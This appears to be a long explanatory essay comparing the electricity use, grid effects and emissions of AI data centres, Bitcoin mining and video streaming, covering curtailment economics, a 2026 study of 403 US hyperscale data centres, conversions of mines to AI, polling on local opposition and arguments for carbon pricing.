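Irish households use much more electricity in winter, for heating and lighting. The country's data centres use nearly the same amount in every season, though their use is growing steadily, from 1.82 TWh in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.99 TWh in the last. This constant load suits power stations that run best without interruption, but it also adds to demand on the coldest evening of the year. Bitcoin mines also run around the clock, unless their owners choose to stop them.

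Streaming's electricity use varies more over the day because much of it powers screens, which people often watch in the evening, when demand from homes is already high. But many viewers would otherwise have watched broadcasts on the same screens, so streaming has probably added less to the evening peak than its total use suggests.

### Why miners switch off

A miner can calculate the electricity price at which mining stops being worthwhile. In late November 2026, machines making a thousand trillion guesses a second earned about $26 a day. At an efficiency of 20 J/TH they draw 20 kilowatts, or 0.48 MWh a day, so they earn

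$26 ÷ 0.48 MWh = about $54 per MWh.

A cryptocurrency miner saves money by stopping when electricity costs more than the mining earns. An interruption destroys no work because each guess a mining computer makes is independent of the last, and no customer is waiting for an answer.

Miners with long-term contracts can also make money by stopping and selling their power back. Suppose a miner has bought power in advance at $40 per MWh and a heatwave pushes the market price to $1,000. After subtracting the $40, the miner would make $14 per MWh by mining or $960 by selling the power back.

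The bitcoin miner Riot Platforms cut its power use in Texas by more than 95% during peak demand in August 2023 and received $31.7 million in credits, according to The Block's *Riot compensated $30 million to shut off Texas bitcoin miners in August*. *Riot Announces August 2023 Production and Operations Updates* (2023) reports that the company mined 333 bitcoins that month, down from 410 in July, and sold 300 for $8.6 million. At that price, the 77 missing coins were worth about $2.2 million, so Riot received roughly 14 times as much in credits as it appears to have lost in mining income. The comparison is rough because Riot may also have cut its power use in July, and the number of coins it mines depends on its competitors.

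Critics objected to the size of the payments. The Austin Chronicle's *ERCOT Paid Bitcoin Miner $31 Million to Conserve While Texans Sweat* (2023) compared them with the $8.9 million Riot made from mining and described ERCOT, the state's grid operator, as an alternative source of income for failing mining companies.

The headline is misleading about who paid. The San Antonio Current divides the money into $7.4 million from ERCOT's demand response programme, which pays customers to use less power when the grid needs it, and $24.2 million in credits for cutting power use. Riot Platforms' *Riot Produces 362 Bitcoin in September 2023* explains that the company earns these credits by selling power it bought in advance back to its utility at market prices. About three-quarters of the money was therefore a gain from trading electricity, not a fee from the grid operator. Other buyers still had to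 pay the high market price.

A better objection is that a mine that shuts down in a heatwave removes only its own demand, so the grid is no safer at that moment than if nobody had built the mine. A mine could make the grid safer only indirectly, for example if its purchases in cheap hours helped to pay for power stations that were then available at peak times. It is still much easier to accommodate than a factory of the same size that cannot stop.

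Miners can also avoid part of the cost of power lines. Blockspace's *Riot mines 484 bitcoin in July amid 160% surge in power credits* (2025) notes that Riot takes part in Texas's Four Coincident Peaks programme, which bases a large customer's share of transmission costs on how much power it draws at the moment of highest demand in each of four summer months. If a mine accounts for 10 MW of the 100 MW that customers would draw at those moments, it can avoid a tenth of the cost by switching off, and the other customers then pay 11% more. That is reasonable if the peaks alone determine how many lines the state needs, but the mine uses the lines all year.

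### AI's need for steady power

AI companies have much less reason to shut down when electricity prices rise. At the construction cost given earlier, an advanced data centre costs about $9,000 a year for each kilowatt of capacity, excluding electricity. A kilowatt running all year uses 8.76 MWh, so the owner has to earn more than $1,000 per MWh to recover the investment, while a miner earns about $54 per MWh. Even if electricity became expensive enough to shut down every mine in Texas, an AI company could still have no financial reason to switch off any servers.

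AI data centres can also change their power use suddenly. According to the IEA, server load repeatedly swings by more than 50% of rated capacity within a second. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. At a site with 500 MW of servers, a 50% swing would be 250 MW, and an ordinary power station cannot adjust its output nearly that fast.

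Batteries can absorb these swings. The IEA expects data centres to install 20 to 25 GW of battery storage by 2030, which could also supply some of their power when the grid is short. Without shutting down completely, operators can also pause a training run after saving its progress, delay work that isn't urgent, or send requests to a data centre in another region. Chatbot replies are harder to delay because a user is waiting for them.

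The possible benefit is large because most grids have spare capacity outside their peak hours. Duke University's Nicholas Institute (2025) found that nearly 100 GW of large new loads could connect to the American grid if they cut their use at peak times. This is an estimate of what the grid could support, not of what AI companies have agreed to do. EPRI's DCFlex initiative is working with more than 60 companies on how to make data centres' electricity use more flexible.

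Faster grid connections may do more than payments to persuade companies to cut their data centres' electricity use when supplies are tight. A data centre that shut down completely for 100 hours a year would lose about 1% of its operating time, far less than it would lose by waiting an extra year for a full connection. The IEA therefore suggests that grid operators offer earlier connections to data centres that agree to such cuts.

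### How a new load changes electricity bills

Much of an electricity bill pays for power plants and lines whose cost hardly depends on how much electricity customers use. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh. A new data centre then buys another 2 TWh and pays the same rate as everyone else.

| Situation | Fixed costs | Sales | Fixed cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
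| Before the data centre | $1.0 billion | 10 TWh | 10.0 cents |
| Existing plants and lines are enough | $1.0 billion | 12 TWh | 8.3 cents |
| New equipment adds $200 million a year | $1.2 billion | 12 TWh | 10.0 cents |
| New equipment adds $400 million a year | $1.4 billion | 12 TWh | 11.7 cents |

The data centre lowers other customers' bills in the second row and raises them in the last. The IEA likewise concludes that data centres do not necessarily raise prices, but warns that they often need new equipment and that their eventual demand is hard to predict. Developers often ask for larger connections than they initially need. If a utility builds for demand that never arrives, its other customers may have to cover the cost. From January 2027, Virginia will require large customers to pay for most of the capacity they reserve, according to the American Action Forum, a policy research group.

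Prices can also rise before anyone builds anything. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the surrounding region, uses auctions to set what it pays power stations to be available when demand is highest. The price for 2025–26 was 833% higher than the previous year's. Existing power stations receive the same price as new ones, so a small shortage can add a large amount to everyone's costs.

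The American Action Forum says demand from AI data centres "contributed" to the 833% increase in capacity auction prices, but does not say how much. Auction prices also depend on how many power stations close and how much the operator expects each remaining one to supply in an emergency. The increase is therefore good evidence that supplies had become tight, but it does not measure the effect of AI. Household bills did not rise by the same proportion, because capacity is only one part of them.

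Virginia has more data centres than any other state, but its household electricity prices recently rose by less than the national average. *Virginia's electricity costs rise amid data center boom* (Axios, 2025) reports that the average household price there rose from 14.95 to 15.41 cents per kWh between May 2024 and May 2025. That is an increase of about 3%, compared with 6.5% nationwide and more than 36% in Maine. If data centres were the main cause of rising American prices, Virginia should have had one of the largest increases.

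But the Virginia figures do not include PJM's new capacity price, which took effect in June 2025, a month after the period ended. They also cover only one year, and utilities often need longer than that to add the cost of new plants and lines to customers' bills.

In a February note quoted by Fortune (2026), Goldman Sachs economists forecast that the burden of higher electricity prices would fall most heavily on poorer households and on areas with many data centres. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income on electricity, so the same price increase costs them proportionally more.

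On this evidence, data centres can raise electricity prices substantially where supply is tight, and AI now accounts for much of their growth. The evidence does not show that AI caused most of the national increase in prices. Bitcoin mines can raise prices in the same way, although those that switch off at peak times add less to the need for new power plants. Streaming is unlikely to have much effect because its load is spread out and comes mostly from equipment that households already had.

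### Emissions from 403 American data centres

In November 2026, a team led by Harvard researchers published a study in Nature Sustainability of hyperscale data centres, the largest in America. The researchers had to estimate the electricity use of individual sites because operators are reluctant to disclose it (Aldern, 2026, *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*).

They began with a commercial list of 675 sites and kept the 403 for which they could establish the floor area, checking the buildings against satellite images. The list gave the power capacity of all but six, which they estimated with a statistical model. An earlier version of the study, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, gives an average capacity of 39.9 MW. The central estimate assumes that sites draw 58% of their capacity on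 average, which gives

403 × 39.9 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.58 = about 82 TWh.

This estimate covers May 2024 to April 2025 and equals about 1.8% of US electricity use. The researchers also tried loads from 48% to 70%, which gave estimates of 68 to 99 TWh.

The news report *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries* (Edwards, 2026) lists Denmark, Finland, Nigeria and Venezuela among the countries that use less electricity than this total. *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (Dominici, 2026) compares the total with Michigan's, which is about 100 TWh a year. Only the upper estimate is close to that figure; the central estimate is 18% lower.

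The researchers assumed that each data centre used the average mix of electricity in its grid region. If a power station generated 10% of a region's electricity, they attributed 10% of the local data centres' use to it. By this method, 54% of the data centres' electricity came from fossil fuels, including 38% from natural gas and 15% from coal. They estimated emissions at 25.7 million tonnes of CO2 a year, with a range of 21 to 31 million. Dominici notes that this is roughly what Denmark emits.

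The central estimates imply about 313 grams of CO2 per kWh, close to the expected figure for that mix of coal and gas. About a quarter of the electricity was used in regions with dirtier power than the national average. Emissions still varied widely by location, with a kilowatt-hour in Wyoming causing more than twice the emissions of one in Oregon.

An earlier study estimated that hyperscale data centres used 22.85 TWh of electricity in 2018 and caused 10.5 million tonnes of emissions. Electricity use had therefore grown about 3.6-fold by 2024–25, and emissions about 2.4-fold. A cleaner power supply is probably part of the reason emissions grew less, but the two studies used different methods.

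The study's 25.7 million tonnes of emissions cannot be attributed to AI alone, because Guidi and colleagues could not tell which buildings ran AI models and which stored files, handled payments or delivered video. They left out cryptocurrency mines. They also left out hundreds of hyperscale sites for lack of data, and they estimate that their sample accounts for 56% to 82% of the electricity that hyperscale centres use in the United States.

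Average emissions also differ from marginal emissions, the extra emissions that a new data centre causes. A regulator deciding on a new site needs the marginal figure. When demand rises, gas or coal plants often supply the increase because hydroelectric and nuclear plants usually cannot produce much more. Blanford and colleagues expect natural gas to dominate the new supply for American data centres under current policies. If gas plants emitting 400 grams per kWh had supplied all 82 TWh, emissions would have been about 33 million tonnes, more than a quarter above the study's estimate.

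Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber studied where American companies have built data centres since 2010 and plan to build them by 2030, and found that the total footprint depends on how much companies build, not where. Moving one data centre can still greatly reduce its own emissions, as the contrast between Wyoming and Oregon shows, but it has little effect on the national total.

### World emissions and onsite gas

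*UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* (2026), a news agency story, reports United Nations University estimates that data centres used 448 TWh of electricity in 2025 and emitted 189 million tonnes of CO2, or about 422 grams per kWh. The university projected 935 TWh and 399 million tonnes for 2030.

The IEA projects lower emissions from data centres than the UN University does, even though its projection is for a later year and assumes more electricity use. It expects about 350 million tonnes in 2035, twice today's level and about 2% of the power sector's emissions. Its central estimate of data centres' electricity use that year is 1,193 TWh, which implies about 293 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour. The UN University's figures imply 427 grams in 2030. The two therefore disagree mainly about how quickly data centres' electricity will become cleaner,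 rather than how much they will use.

By a rough estimate, the 155 TWh used by AI-focused data centres in 2025 would have caused about 65 million tonnes of emissions, at the UN University's average of 422 grams per kilowatt-hour. Cambridge's preliminary figure for Bitcoin is lower, at 48 million tonnes a year, mainly because miners reported using cleaner power. Streaming's 150 to 400 TWh, which includes screens, would cause about 70 to 180 million tonnes at the world average carbon intensity.

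AI's emissions could rise faster than its electricity use if more companies generate their own power from gas. Some American developers have chosen to do so because a grid connection can take many years. The IEA analysed satellite images and found that about a fifth of these projects have begun clearing land or building.

A data centre without a grid connection needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and maintenance, whereas customers on a grid share spare capacity. The IEA estimates that developers have to install 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre needs. A 500 MW site would therefore need 650 to 850 MW of generators. Gas turbines are also scarce, so building a private power station may not be faster than waiting for a grid connection.

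The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas generation to supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. If 20 GW of generators served a constant demand of 14 GW and emitted 400 grams of CO2 per kWh, they would produce about 123 TWh a year and emit 49 million tonnes of CO2, nearly twice the Harvard team's estimate for all 403 data centres. Onsite plants can spare other customers the cost of new power lines, but the emissions of a data centre that relies on them do not fall when the surrounding grid becomes cleaner.

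### Converting Bitcoin mines to AI

Cryptocurrency miners own land with large, working grid connections, which AI companies urgently need. The connection, the substation and often the permits can stay in place when a mine becomes an AI data centre.

Little else at a mining site can be reused for AI. Mining chips cannot run AI models, and many mines are simple sheds cooled by fans. According to the IEA, by 2027 a refrigerator-sized rack of AI servers could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers and weigh more than a pick-up truck. A converted site therefore usually needs new buildings, cooling and backup power, as well as much faster network connections.

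The possible income explains why miners accept that cost. Riot earned $647.4 million in 2025 and mined 5,686 bitcoins. Its data-centre lease with the chip company AMD was in operation by its March 2026 results. Later in 2026, the Taiwanese outlet 蕃新聞 reported that Riot had leased 910 MW to a leading AI laboratory for 15 years and that its long-term contract revenue had reached $38 billion. If nearly all of that came from the laboratory's lease, the lease would bring in about $2.5 billion a year, or roughly $320 per MWh at full load. That is about six times what mining earned per MWh in late November.

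Converting a cryptocurrency mine into an AI data centre is likely to add to the world's electricity use, because most of the lost mining will probably reappear elsewhere over time. Suppose a 1 GW mine closes on a network that draws 20 GW. The number of guesses falls by about 5%, and the difficulty of mining falls to match. The total reward stays the same, so the remaining miners each earn about 5% more and can afford to restart old machines or buy new ones.

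Some mining may disappear for good if AI companies take the cheapest power. At the bitcoin price of 27 November 2026, miners could use up to 177 TWh a year at a typical all-in cost of $55.50 per MWh. If competition for sites raised that cost to $60, the maximum would fall to 164 TWh. An AI company that could not lease a mine might also build elsewhere a few years later. Converting mines to data centres therefore probably adds to total electricity use, but by less than the full demand of the new data centres.

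Replacing a cryptocurrency mine with an AI data centre can have a large local effect even if the site's annual electricity use stays the same. A 1 GW mine that cuts its load by 95% in a heatwave draws only 50 MW at the peak. If an AI data centre takes over the mine's grid connection and runs at full power throughout, the grid has to supply another 950 MW.

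## Arguments for and against singling out AI

People who object to singling out AI may be defending a person who asks a chatbot a question, a company that wants to build a data centre, or an industry that faces a law written only for it. Evidence that supports one of these defences may not support the others.

| Target | Example | Evidence that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Telling a friend not to use ChatGPT | How much electricity one more request adds |
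| Companies and their building plans | Opposing a new site | Total use, growth and effects on the local grid |
| AI in law | A reporting duty for AI data centres only | A difference between AI and other large users of electricity that calls for a separate rule |

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for a text prompt is good evidence against blaming users, and 50% growth in AI-focused data centres does not make a single question wasteful. However, the per-prompt figure has no bearing on whether a utility should connect a 500 MW site.

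A strong case against a building plan may also lead to a law that does not mention AI. Virginia's new charge for reserved capacity will apply to large customers whatever they do with the power. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports that Maine legislators passed an 18-month moratorium on hyperscale data centres. Such sites also store files and deliver video, so the ban would not have affected AI alone. The governor vetoed it because it did not exempt a project that the local town had already approved at a former mill.

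### Blaming users

Ritchie writes in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?* that many climate-conscious people feel guilty about using ChatGPT and judge others for it. She felt some of that guilt herself until she looked at the numbers. Even at the old estimate of 3 Wh per query, ten queries a day come to about 0.2% of the average Briton's share of national electricity use, or about 0.02% at 0.3 Wh per query.

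In *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad*, Masley estimates that a prompt accounts for less than 1/150,000 of an average American's daily emissions, even including training, hardware and idle chips. By his figures, someone would have to send at least 1,000 prompts in a day to add 1% to their emissions, and reading the replies would take six and a half hours. He adds that a person who spends the day this way isn't driving or shopping, so their emissions probably fall. That depends on what they would have done instead, since someone who would have read a library book wouldn't reduce their emissions by using ChatGPT.

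The usual reply is that small acts add up. One of Ritchie's readers compared chatbots to fast fashion, where each purchase does little harm but millions of them do a lot. Masley answers that the total can be large, but if chatbot questions make up a tiny part of each person's emissions, they also make up a tiny part of everyone's combined. That arithmetic is right. By Ritchie's generous estimate, all the world's text queries account for about 2% of the electricity used in AI-focused data centres, so even a complete boycott of chatbot questions would directly save very little.

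A stronger argument against using AI is that it shows companies there is demand and encourages them to build more. Nobody has measured this effect. It is probably larger for a business that pays for thousands of subscriptions than for someone who asks a free chatbot for a recipe.

Ritchie does not extend her defence to people who generate a lot of video, and she says AI's total energy demand is a problem. In a later article, she adds that the footprint of someone who uses agents heavily is "not so negligible". In *Is ChatGPT bad for the environment?*, Gilbert (2025) likewise wants less attention on individual use and more openness from companies about the climate impact of developing their models.

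### The consistency argument

Defenders of AI often argue that its critics are inconsistent. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Activities that use the same amount of energy deserve the same criticism.
2. Bitcoin mining and streaming use as much electricity as AI.
3. Critics attack AI and leave the other two alone.
4. Therefore their criticism of AI is unfair.

The claim that AI, cryptocurrency mining and video streaming use similar amounts of energy was roughly true in 2025, if streaming included networks and home equipment. AI has very probably overtaken Bitcoin since then.

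Many critics of AI's energy use have also criticized cryptocurrency mining or video streaming. Bitcoin and streaming each drew a wave of criticism before AI did, and de Vries-Gao published estimates of Bitcoin's electricity use years before he turned to AI. Anyone who accuses AI's critics of inconsistency therefore has to identify which critics are inconsistent.

Opinion polls suggest that many people single out AI, although the clearest examples involve neither Bitcoin nor streaming. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports a 2026 AP-NORC poll in which only about three in ten Americans were highly concerned about the environmental impact of meat production or air travel, far fewer than for AI. Aircraft emit close to a billion tonnes of CO2 a year, roughly 15 times the estimate for AI-focused data centres in 2025.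 The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The data center panic is winning while China cheers* (2026) cites a Heatmap poll in which people were more willing to accept a coal or gas plant nearby than a data centre.

The first premise, that equal energy use deserves equal criticism, is the weakest. A hospital and an empty office block with its lights on may use the same amount of electricity, but few people would criticise them equally. The premise holds only if the two activities also have similar emissions, effects on the grid and benefits, and are equally easy to change. With those conditions added, a critic can answer the argument by pointing to a relevant difference.

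### When "others do it too" is a fair reply

Anyone who cites Bitcoin's electricity use to show that AI's is harmless commits the fallacy known as *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". In the same way, a driver caught speeding cannot escape a fine by pointing out that other cars were going just as fast, because their speed doesn't make the driver's any safer.

Criticising only AI can be unfair, just as it would be unfair for police to stop only red cars for speeding. Someone who condemns AI's electricity use in 2025 but sees nothing wrong with Bitcoin's, which was probably larger, has to name a difference between them or change one of the two judgements. Either dropping the criticism of AI or criticising Bitcoin too would make the critic consistent.

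Using a familiar activity to show the size of an unfamiliar number is legitimate. Comparing the energy used by a text prompt with that used by seconds of television helps people who have no sense of what a watt-hour is, as long as both figures cover the same equipment.

Masley argues in *AI and the environment* that every industry adds new emissions every day, so treating data centres as special because the buildings are new "normalizes much larger sources" that people have stopped noticing. He is right that a tonne of CO2 from a new building does no more harm than a tonne from an old one, but changing a building is often much cheaper before it is built.

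### Reasons for treating AI differently

Critics offer five main reasons for treating AI differently, and Bitcoin and streaming share some of them.

| Reason | AI | Bitcoin | Streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in electricity use | Yes | Until late 2025 | Much slower than growth in viewing |
| Concentration in a few places | Yes | Yes, but mines can switch off | No |
| Secrecy about figures | Yes | Partly | Partly |
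| Use that people did not ask for | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes, as with video that plays automatically |
| Large decisions still open | Yes | Some, but mining moves easily | Few |

Growth in electricity demand matters because power companies have to plan years ahead, but it matters more in some places than in others. Ritchie reports that the IEA expects data centres to account for about 9% of the growth in world electricity demand over the next five years, and for as much as half of it in the United States. That is a strong reason for American planners to pay special attention to AI, but a much weaker reason to treat AI as a leading cause of climate change.

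Concentrated demand is also a bigger problem for grids than for the climate. Ritchie points out that local grids would also struggle if a handful of places had to power all the world's kettles or washing machines. Masley compares a data centre to a stadium, which strains the grid more than a coffee shop because it serves far more people at once. Both comparisons show that a concentrated load isn't necessarily wasteful, though it can still burden the people who live near it.

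Secrecy about energy use is a fair complaint against AI companies. Ritchie called it "crazy" that outsiders were left debating whether their estimates were ten times too high when the companies knew the answer. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher who has measured the energy use of many AI models, and her co-authors argued in *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) that the lack of data allows unreliable estimates to spread. Without that data, De Vries-Gao had to estimate AI's energy use from the supply of chips.

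Like AI companies, Bitcoin miners and streaming companies disclose only part of their energy use. This secrecy justifies demanding figures from all of them, most urgently from AI companies, whose use is large and growing, but it doesn't justify assuming that the highest estimates are right. When Google published its figure for a text prompt, it was far lower than the estimate critics had been repeating.

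People also encounter AI without choosing to, in search summaries, social media feeds and office software. A computer science student told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that he felt pressured to use AI to stay competitive for jobs, despite his concerns about it. Hardly anyone has to use Bitcoin, though people living near a mine may have to put up with its noise. Unwanted use is a reason to criticise the companies that add AI to their products, and a further reason not to blame users.

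The best reason for treating AI differently is that many decisions about its energy use are still open. Developers have not yet built most of the data centres they have proposed, and governments can still set conditions on where the centres get their power, who pays for new power lines and whether the centres must use less electricity at peak times. More than 530 American counties and towns have already restricted or banned data centres, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Governments have fewer such choices with streaming, because most of its electricity goes to televisions, routers and networks that are already in place.

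A local ban on AI data centers protects the local grid but may barely change world emissions, because the work can move elsewhere, as Bitcoin mining does. A company refused permission in one county can install the same scarce chips in the next. National rules are harder to avoid.

### Judging energy by what it yields

If using energy is not wrong in itself, critics should ask what people get in return. But it is hard to measure that benefit and to decide who should measure it.

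One answer is to let the market decide who uses the electricity, because whoever pays most for it values it most. An AI data centre has to earn many times as much from each megawatt-hour as a Bitcoin miner does, so by this measure the electricity does far more good in the data centre.

Willingness to pay is a flawed measure because it depends on how much money people have. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia, asked 2,642 Americans who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would win their support.

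| Household income | Median rebate |
|---|---|
| Under $75,000 | $10,000 |
| $75,000 to $150,000 | $25,000 |
| Over $150,000 | $50,000 |

A company that looked for the cheapest consent would build in the poorest areas, although noise and pollution bother poor people as much as rich people. Of those asked, 22% would either require more than $1 million or refuse any sum.

Results also depend on how researchers ask such questions and summarise the replies. EPIC reports that the average American would pay about $29 a month to combat climate change, yet most are unwilling to pay a monthly carbon fee. A minority willing to pay a lot can raise the average well above what most people would accept.

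Market payments also leave out the harm that emissions do to people who aren't part of the sale. They understate the value of free services, since many people would pay for YouTube or a chatbot if they had to. For AI, they include money from investors betting on future benefits that may never arrive.

Governments could instead rank uses of electricity, but few people would want officials to decide whether a comedy is worth more than a chatbot's answer. Leaving everything to the companies is also unpopular. In a January 2026 survey for the campaign group Climate Power (2026), 69% of Americans agreed that a small group of private technology companies should not make the decisions about AI alone, and 17% disagreed. A compromise would be to charge every large user the full cost of its grid connection and emissions, then let people decide what is worth the price. This has some support. In EPIC's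 poll, 73% wanted data centres to pay for grid upgrades and 62% wanted companies to pay a carbon tax.

### The benefits of mining, entertainment and AI

Bitcoin's defenders say its electricity supports a form of money that no bank or government controls. *Myth*, published by 21shares, which sells Bitcoin investment products, concedes that the energy use is real but defends it by pointing to renewable power and to the energy used by the banking system. The comparison with banks is unfair because Bitcoin can record only a tiny fraction of the world's cashless payments, while banks also lend money and run branches. Most Bitcoin owners still use a bank, so the electricity used for mining comes on top of what banks use instead of replacing it.

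Mining's electricity use is harder to justify. Even someone who values a currency without banks can ask whether it needs so much, since Ethereum, which now secures its ledger with deposits instead of mining, uses almost none. Supporters of mining reply that deposits don't protect a ledger as well as proof of work does. If they are right, the benefit of mining is the extra security, not the whole value of Bitcoin.

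Streaming gives billions of people entertainment, news and lessons, and hardly anyone asks viewers to justify the electricity a film uses. A critic who demands that AI be useful but accepts streaming for enjoyment alone applies a double standard. People also use chatbots for fun, and a funny picture made by AI is as legitimate as a funny video. The amount of electricity still matters, however, and people who run AI agents all day for amusement use far more than ordinary viewers.

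AI's defenders point to its wide range of uses. In ITIF's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored form of development*, Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank, calls data centres essential infrastructure that makes AI useful at scale and compares them to highways. The comparison is partly persuasive, since a road can be worth building even if many of the trips on it are pointless. But roads also encouraged people to drive more, and governments often built too many of them.

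Many Americans doubt the benefits of data centres. In the AP-NORC poll, only about a quarter said data centres were very or extremely beneficial for technological advancement, and about a fifth said the same of job creation. The companies could answer some of these doubts by publishing what their data centres use electricity for. Outsiders cannot tell how much goes to medical research, programming, advertising or failed experiments, so neither defenders nor critics can weigh the benefits against the electricity used.

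### Whether AI will save energy elsewhere

Some defenders argue that AI will save more energy than it uses by running buildings, factories, vehicles and power grids more efficiently. AI-focused data centres used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, so cutting all other electricity use by about 0.5% would offset that. The IEA estimated in 2025 that widespread use of existing AI applications could reduce emissions in 2035 by about 5% of the energy-related total, several times what it expects data centres to emit.

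That estimate describes what could happen if many industries adopted the technology, and the IEA warned that nothing yet ensured they would. Much of the saving would also come from fairly small models that forecast demand or adjust machinery. These models don't need the giant data centres that companies are building for chatbots and agents, so their savings do little to justify building those centres.

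The same tools can also increase energy use. An oil company can use AI to find and extract more oil, and cheaper deliveries may lead people to order more goods. Masley gives the example of Google Maps, which shortens many car journeys but may encourage people to drive more often. He concludes that most of AI's environmental effects will come from how people use it, and that the effects of running it are a distraction.

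Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford also think that the debate has concentrated too much on direct effects, but in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025) they argue that AI's indirect effects could include more consumption, and that efficiency alone won't guarantee less environmental harm. Both sides may be right that indirect effects matter most. Nobody has measured them well enough to say whether they will save energy overall, so for now promised savings should not be subtracted from the electricity that data centres are certainly using.

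### What the public objects to

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area in March 2026, while 53% opposed a nuclear power station. Gallup later asked opponents of data centres to explain why in their own words. The table combines Gallup's results with further figures from The Washington Times (2026).

| Reason given by opponents | Share |
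|---|---|
| Use of resources | 50% |
| Water, specifically | 18% |
| Energy, specifically | 18% |
| Local quality of life | 22% |
| Cost of living | 20% |
| Pollution, including noise | 16% |
| General negative views of AI | 14% |

Energy plays a much larger role in other polls. In a Quinnipiac University poll the same month, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026). People are more likely to agree with a reason a pollster suggests than to think of it themselves, which may explain much of the gap.

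Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere used a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans to test which beliefs best predicted their views on data centres (Salata Institute, *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, 2026). People who thought a data centre would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. That difference fell by about half after he accounted for their views on pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Expectations about quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor.

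These results raise the possibility that objections to AI's energy use partly reflect other objections to AI. Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey finds AI skepticism is fueling opposition* (2026) supports this, reporting that attitudes to AI and large technology companies predicted opposition better than living near a data centre did. The data come from a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the public affairs firm Milltown Partners, whose methods appear in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). The finding is only a correlation. People who dislike AI may be more willing to believe bad news about its electricity use, or the bad news may have made them dislike AI.

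An experiment at the University of Virginia offers better evidence. Researchers randomly assigned people to consider a data centre, a warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. They concluded in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) that people judged each of the other facilities on its own pros and cons, but treated a data centre as a chance to judge the whole AI industry.

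Ansolabehere had reached the opposite conclusion, that Americans judge data centres much as they judge other large projects. On his scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), data centres scored 0.51, between petrochemical plants at 0.37 and car factories at 0.57. Opinion had hardened by the time of the Virginia experiment, which may explain the difference. The wording may also explain it, because the Virginia surveys described the data centre as supporting AI, while his seems to have asked only about a data centre.

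Dislike of AI cannot explain all of the recent rise in opposition to local data centres. Opposition rose by 12 percentage points in four months to reach 61% in summer 2026, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026). Over the same period, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country stayed at 39%.

Two other surveys tested how much opinion would change if developers addressed a particular objection. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) asked voters about a local data centre with and without AI safety rules. Climate Power (2026) compared support for data centres running on clean power and on fossil fuels. Net support is the share in favour minus the share against.

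| Change offered | Net support without it | Net support with it |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety rules | −36 points | +9 points |
| Clean power instead of fossil fuels | −16 points | +25 points |

The two changes had similar effects (45 and 41 points), so people seem to care about energy in its own right, as well as worrying about AI. Each organisation found strong support for the policy it works on, and a poll that mentions only one remedy probably exaggerates that remedy's importance.

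People's motives do not determine whether their arguments are correct. Someone who mainly fears losing a job to AI may still be right that a new data centre will strain the local grid. But clean power alone would not satisfy that person, nor would proof that Netflix uses more energy.

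## Whether criticism should be aimed at the economic system instead

Some people see little point in arguing about whether AI, Bitcoin or streaming wastes the most electricity, because they blame the economy that produces all three, though they don't all blame the same part of it.

| Where the fault lies | Who usually says so | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Polluters don't pay for the harm they cause | Economists | A price on carbon, whatever emits it |
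| The power supply is too dirty or grows too slowly | Climate campaigners, and free-market writers who blame regulation | New power stations and lines, built faster |
| The economy depends on growth, so companies turn savings into more production | Degrowth writers and other critics of capitalism | Less production and consumption |

The differences matter in practice. A carbon price could leave AI almost untouched, while degrowth would close much of the industry.

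### Pollution without a price

The economists' version goes back to Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Pigou described sales that harm outsiders who cannot make the seller compensate them. Factory smoke in a large town, for example, dirties clothes, damages buildings, and forces people to pay for extra lighting. The factory owner bears none of these costs, so the goods are too cheap and the factory makes too many of them. Pigou thought the state could correct this, most obviously with a tax.

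A single tax suits carbon dioxide better than it suits smoke, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm to the climate wherever it comes from. The *Economists' Statement on Carbon Dividends*, whose original signatories included 28 Nobel laureates and four former heads of the US Federal Reserve, recommends a carbon tax that rises every year until emissions fall far enough. The government would return the revenue to citizens in equal payments, and the tax would replace less efficient rules.

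A uniform carbon tax is cheaper than separate rules because companies cut emissions wherever that costs least. Suppose a cement works can avoid emitting a tonne for $40 and a data centre can do it for $200. A rule that makes each of them avoid one tonne costs $240. Under a tax of $100 a tonne, the cement works might avoid both tonnes for $80 while the data centre pays the tax, and total emissions would fall by the same amount. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Leading Economists Offer 5 Carbon Tax Recommendations* accepts this economic principle but notes that the strength of the effect depends on the details of the tax.

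*Artificial intelligence underscores the need for carbon pricing*, a newsletter post by energyprof, applies carbon pricing to AI. It argues that nobody knows enough to decide centrally how much energy AI should use, but a technology company that has to pay for its emissions can judge whether a particular use of AI is worth the cost. Officials would then not need to rank AI against video streaming.

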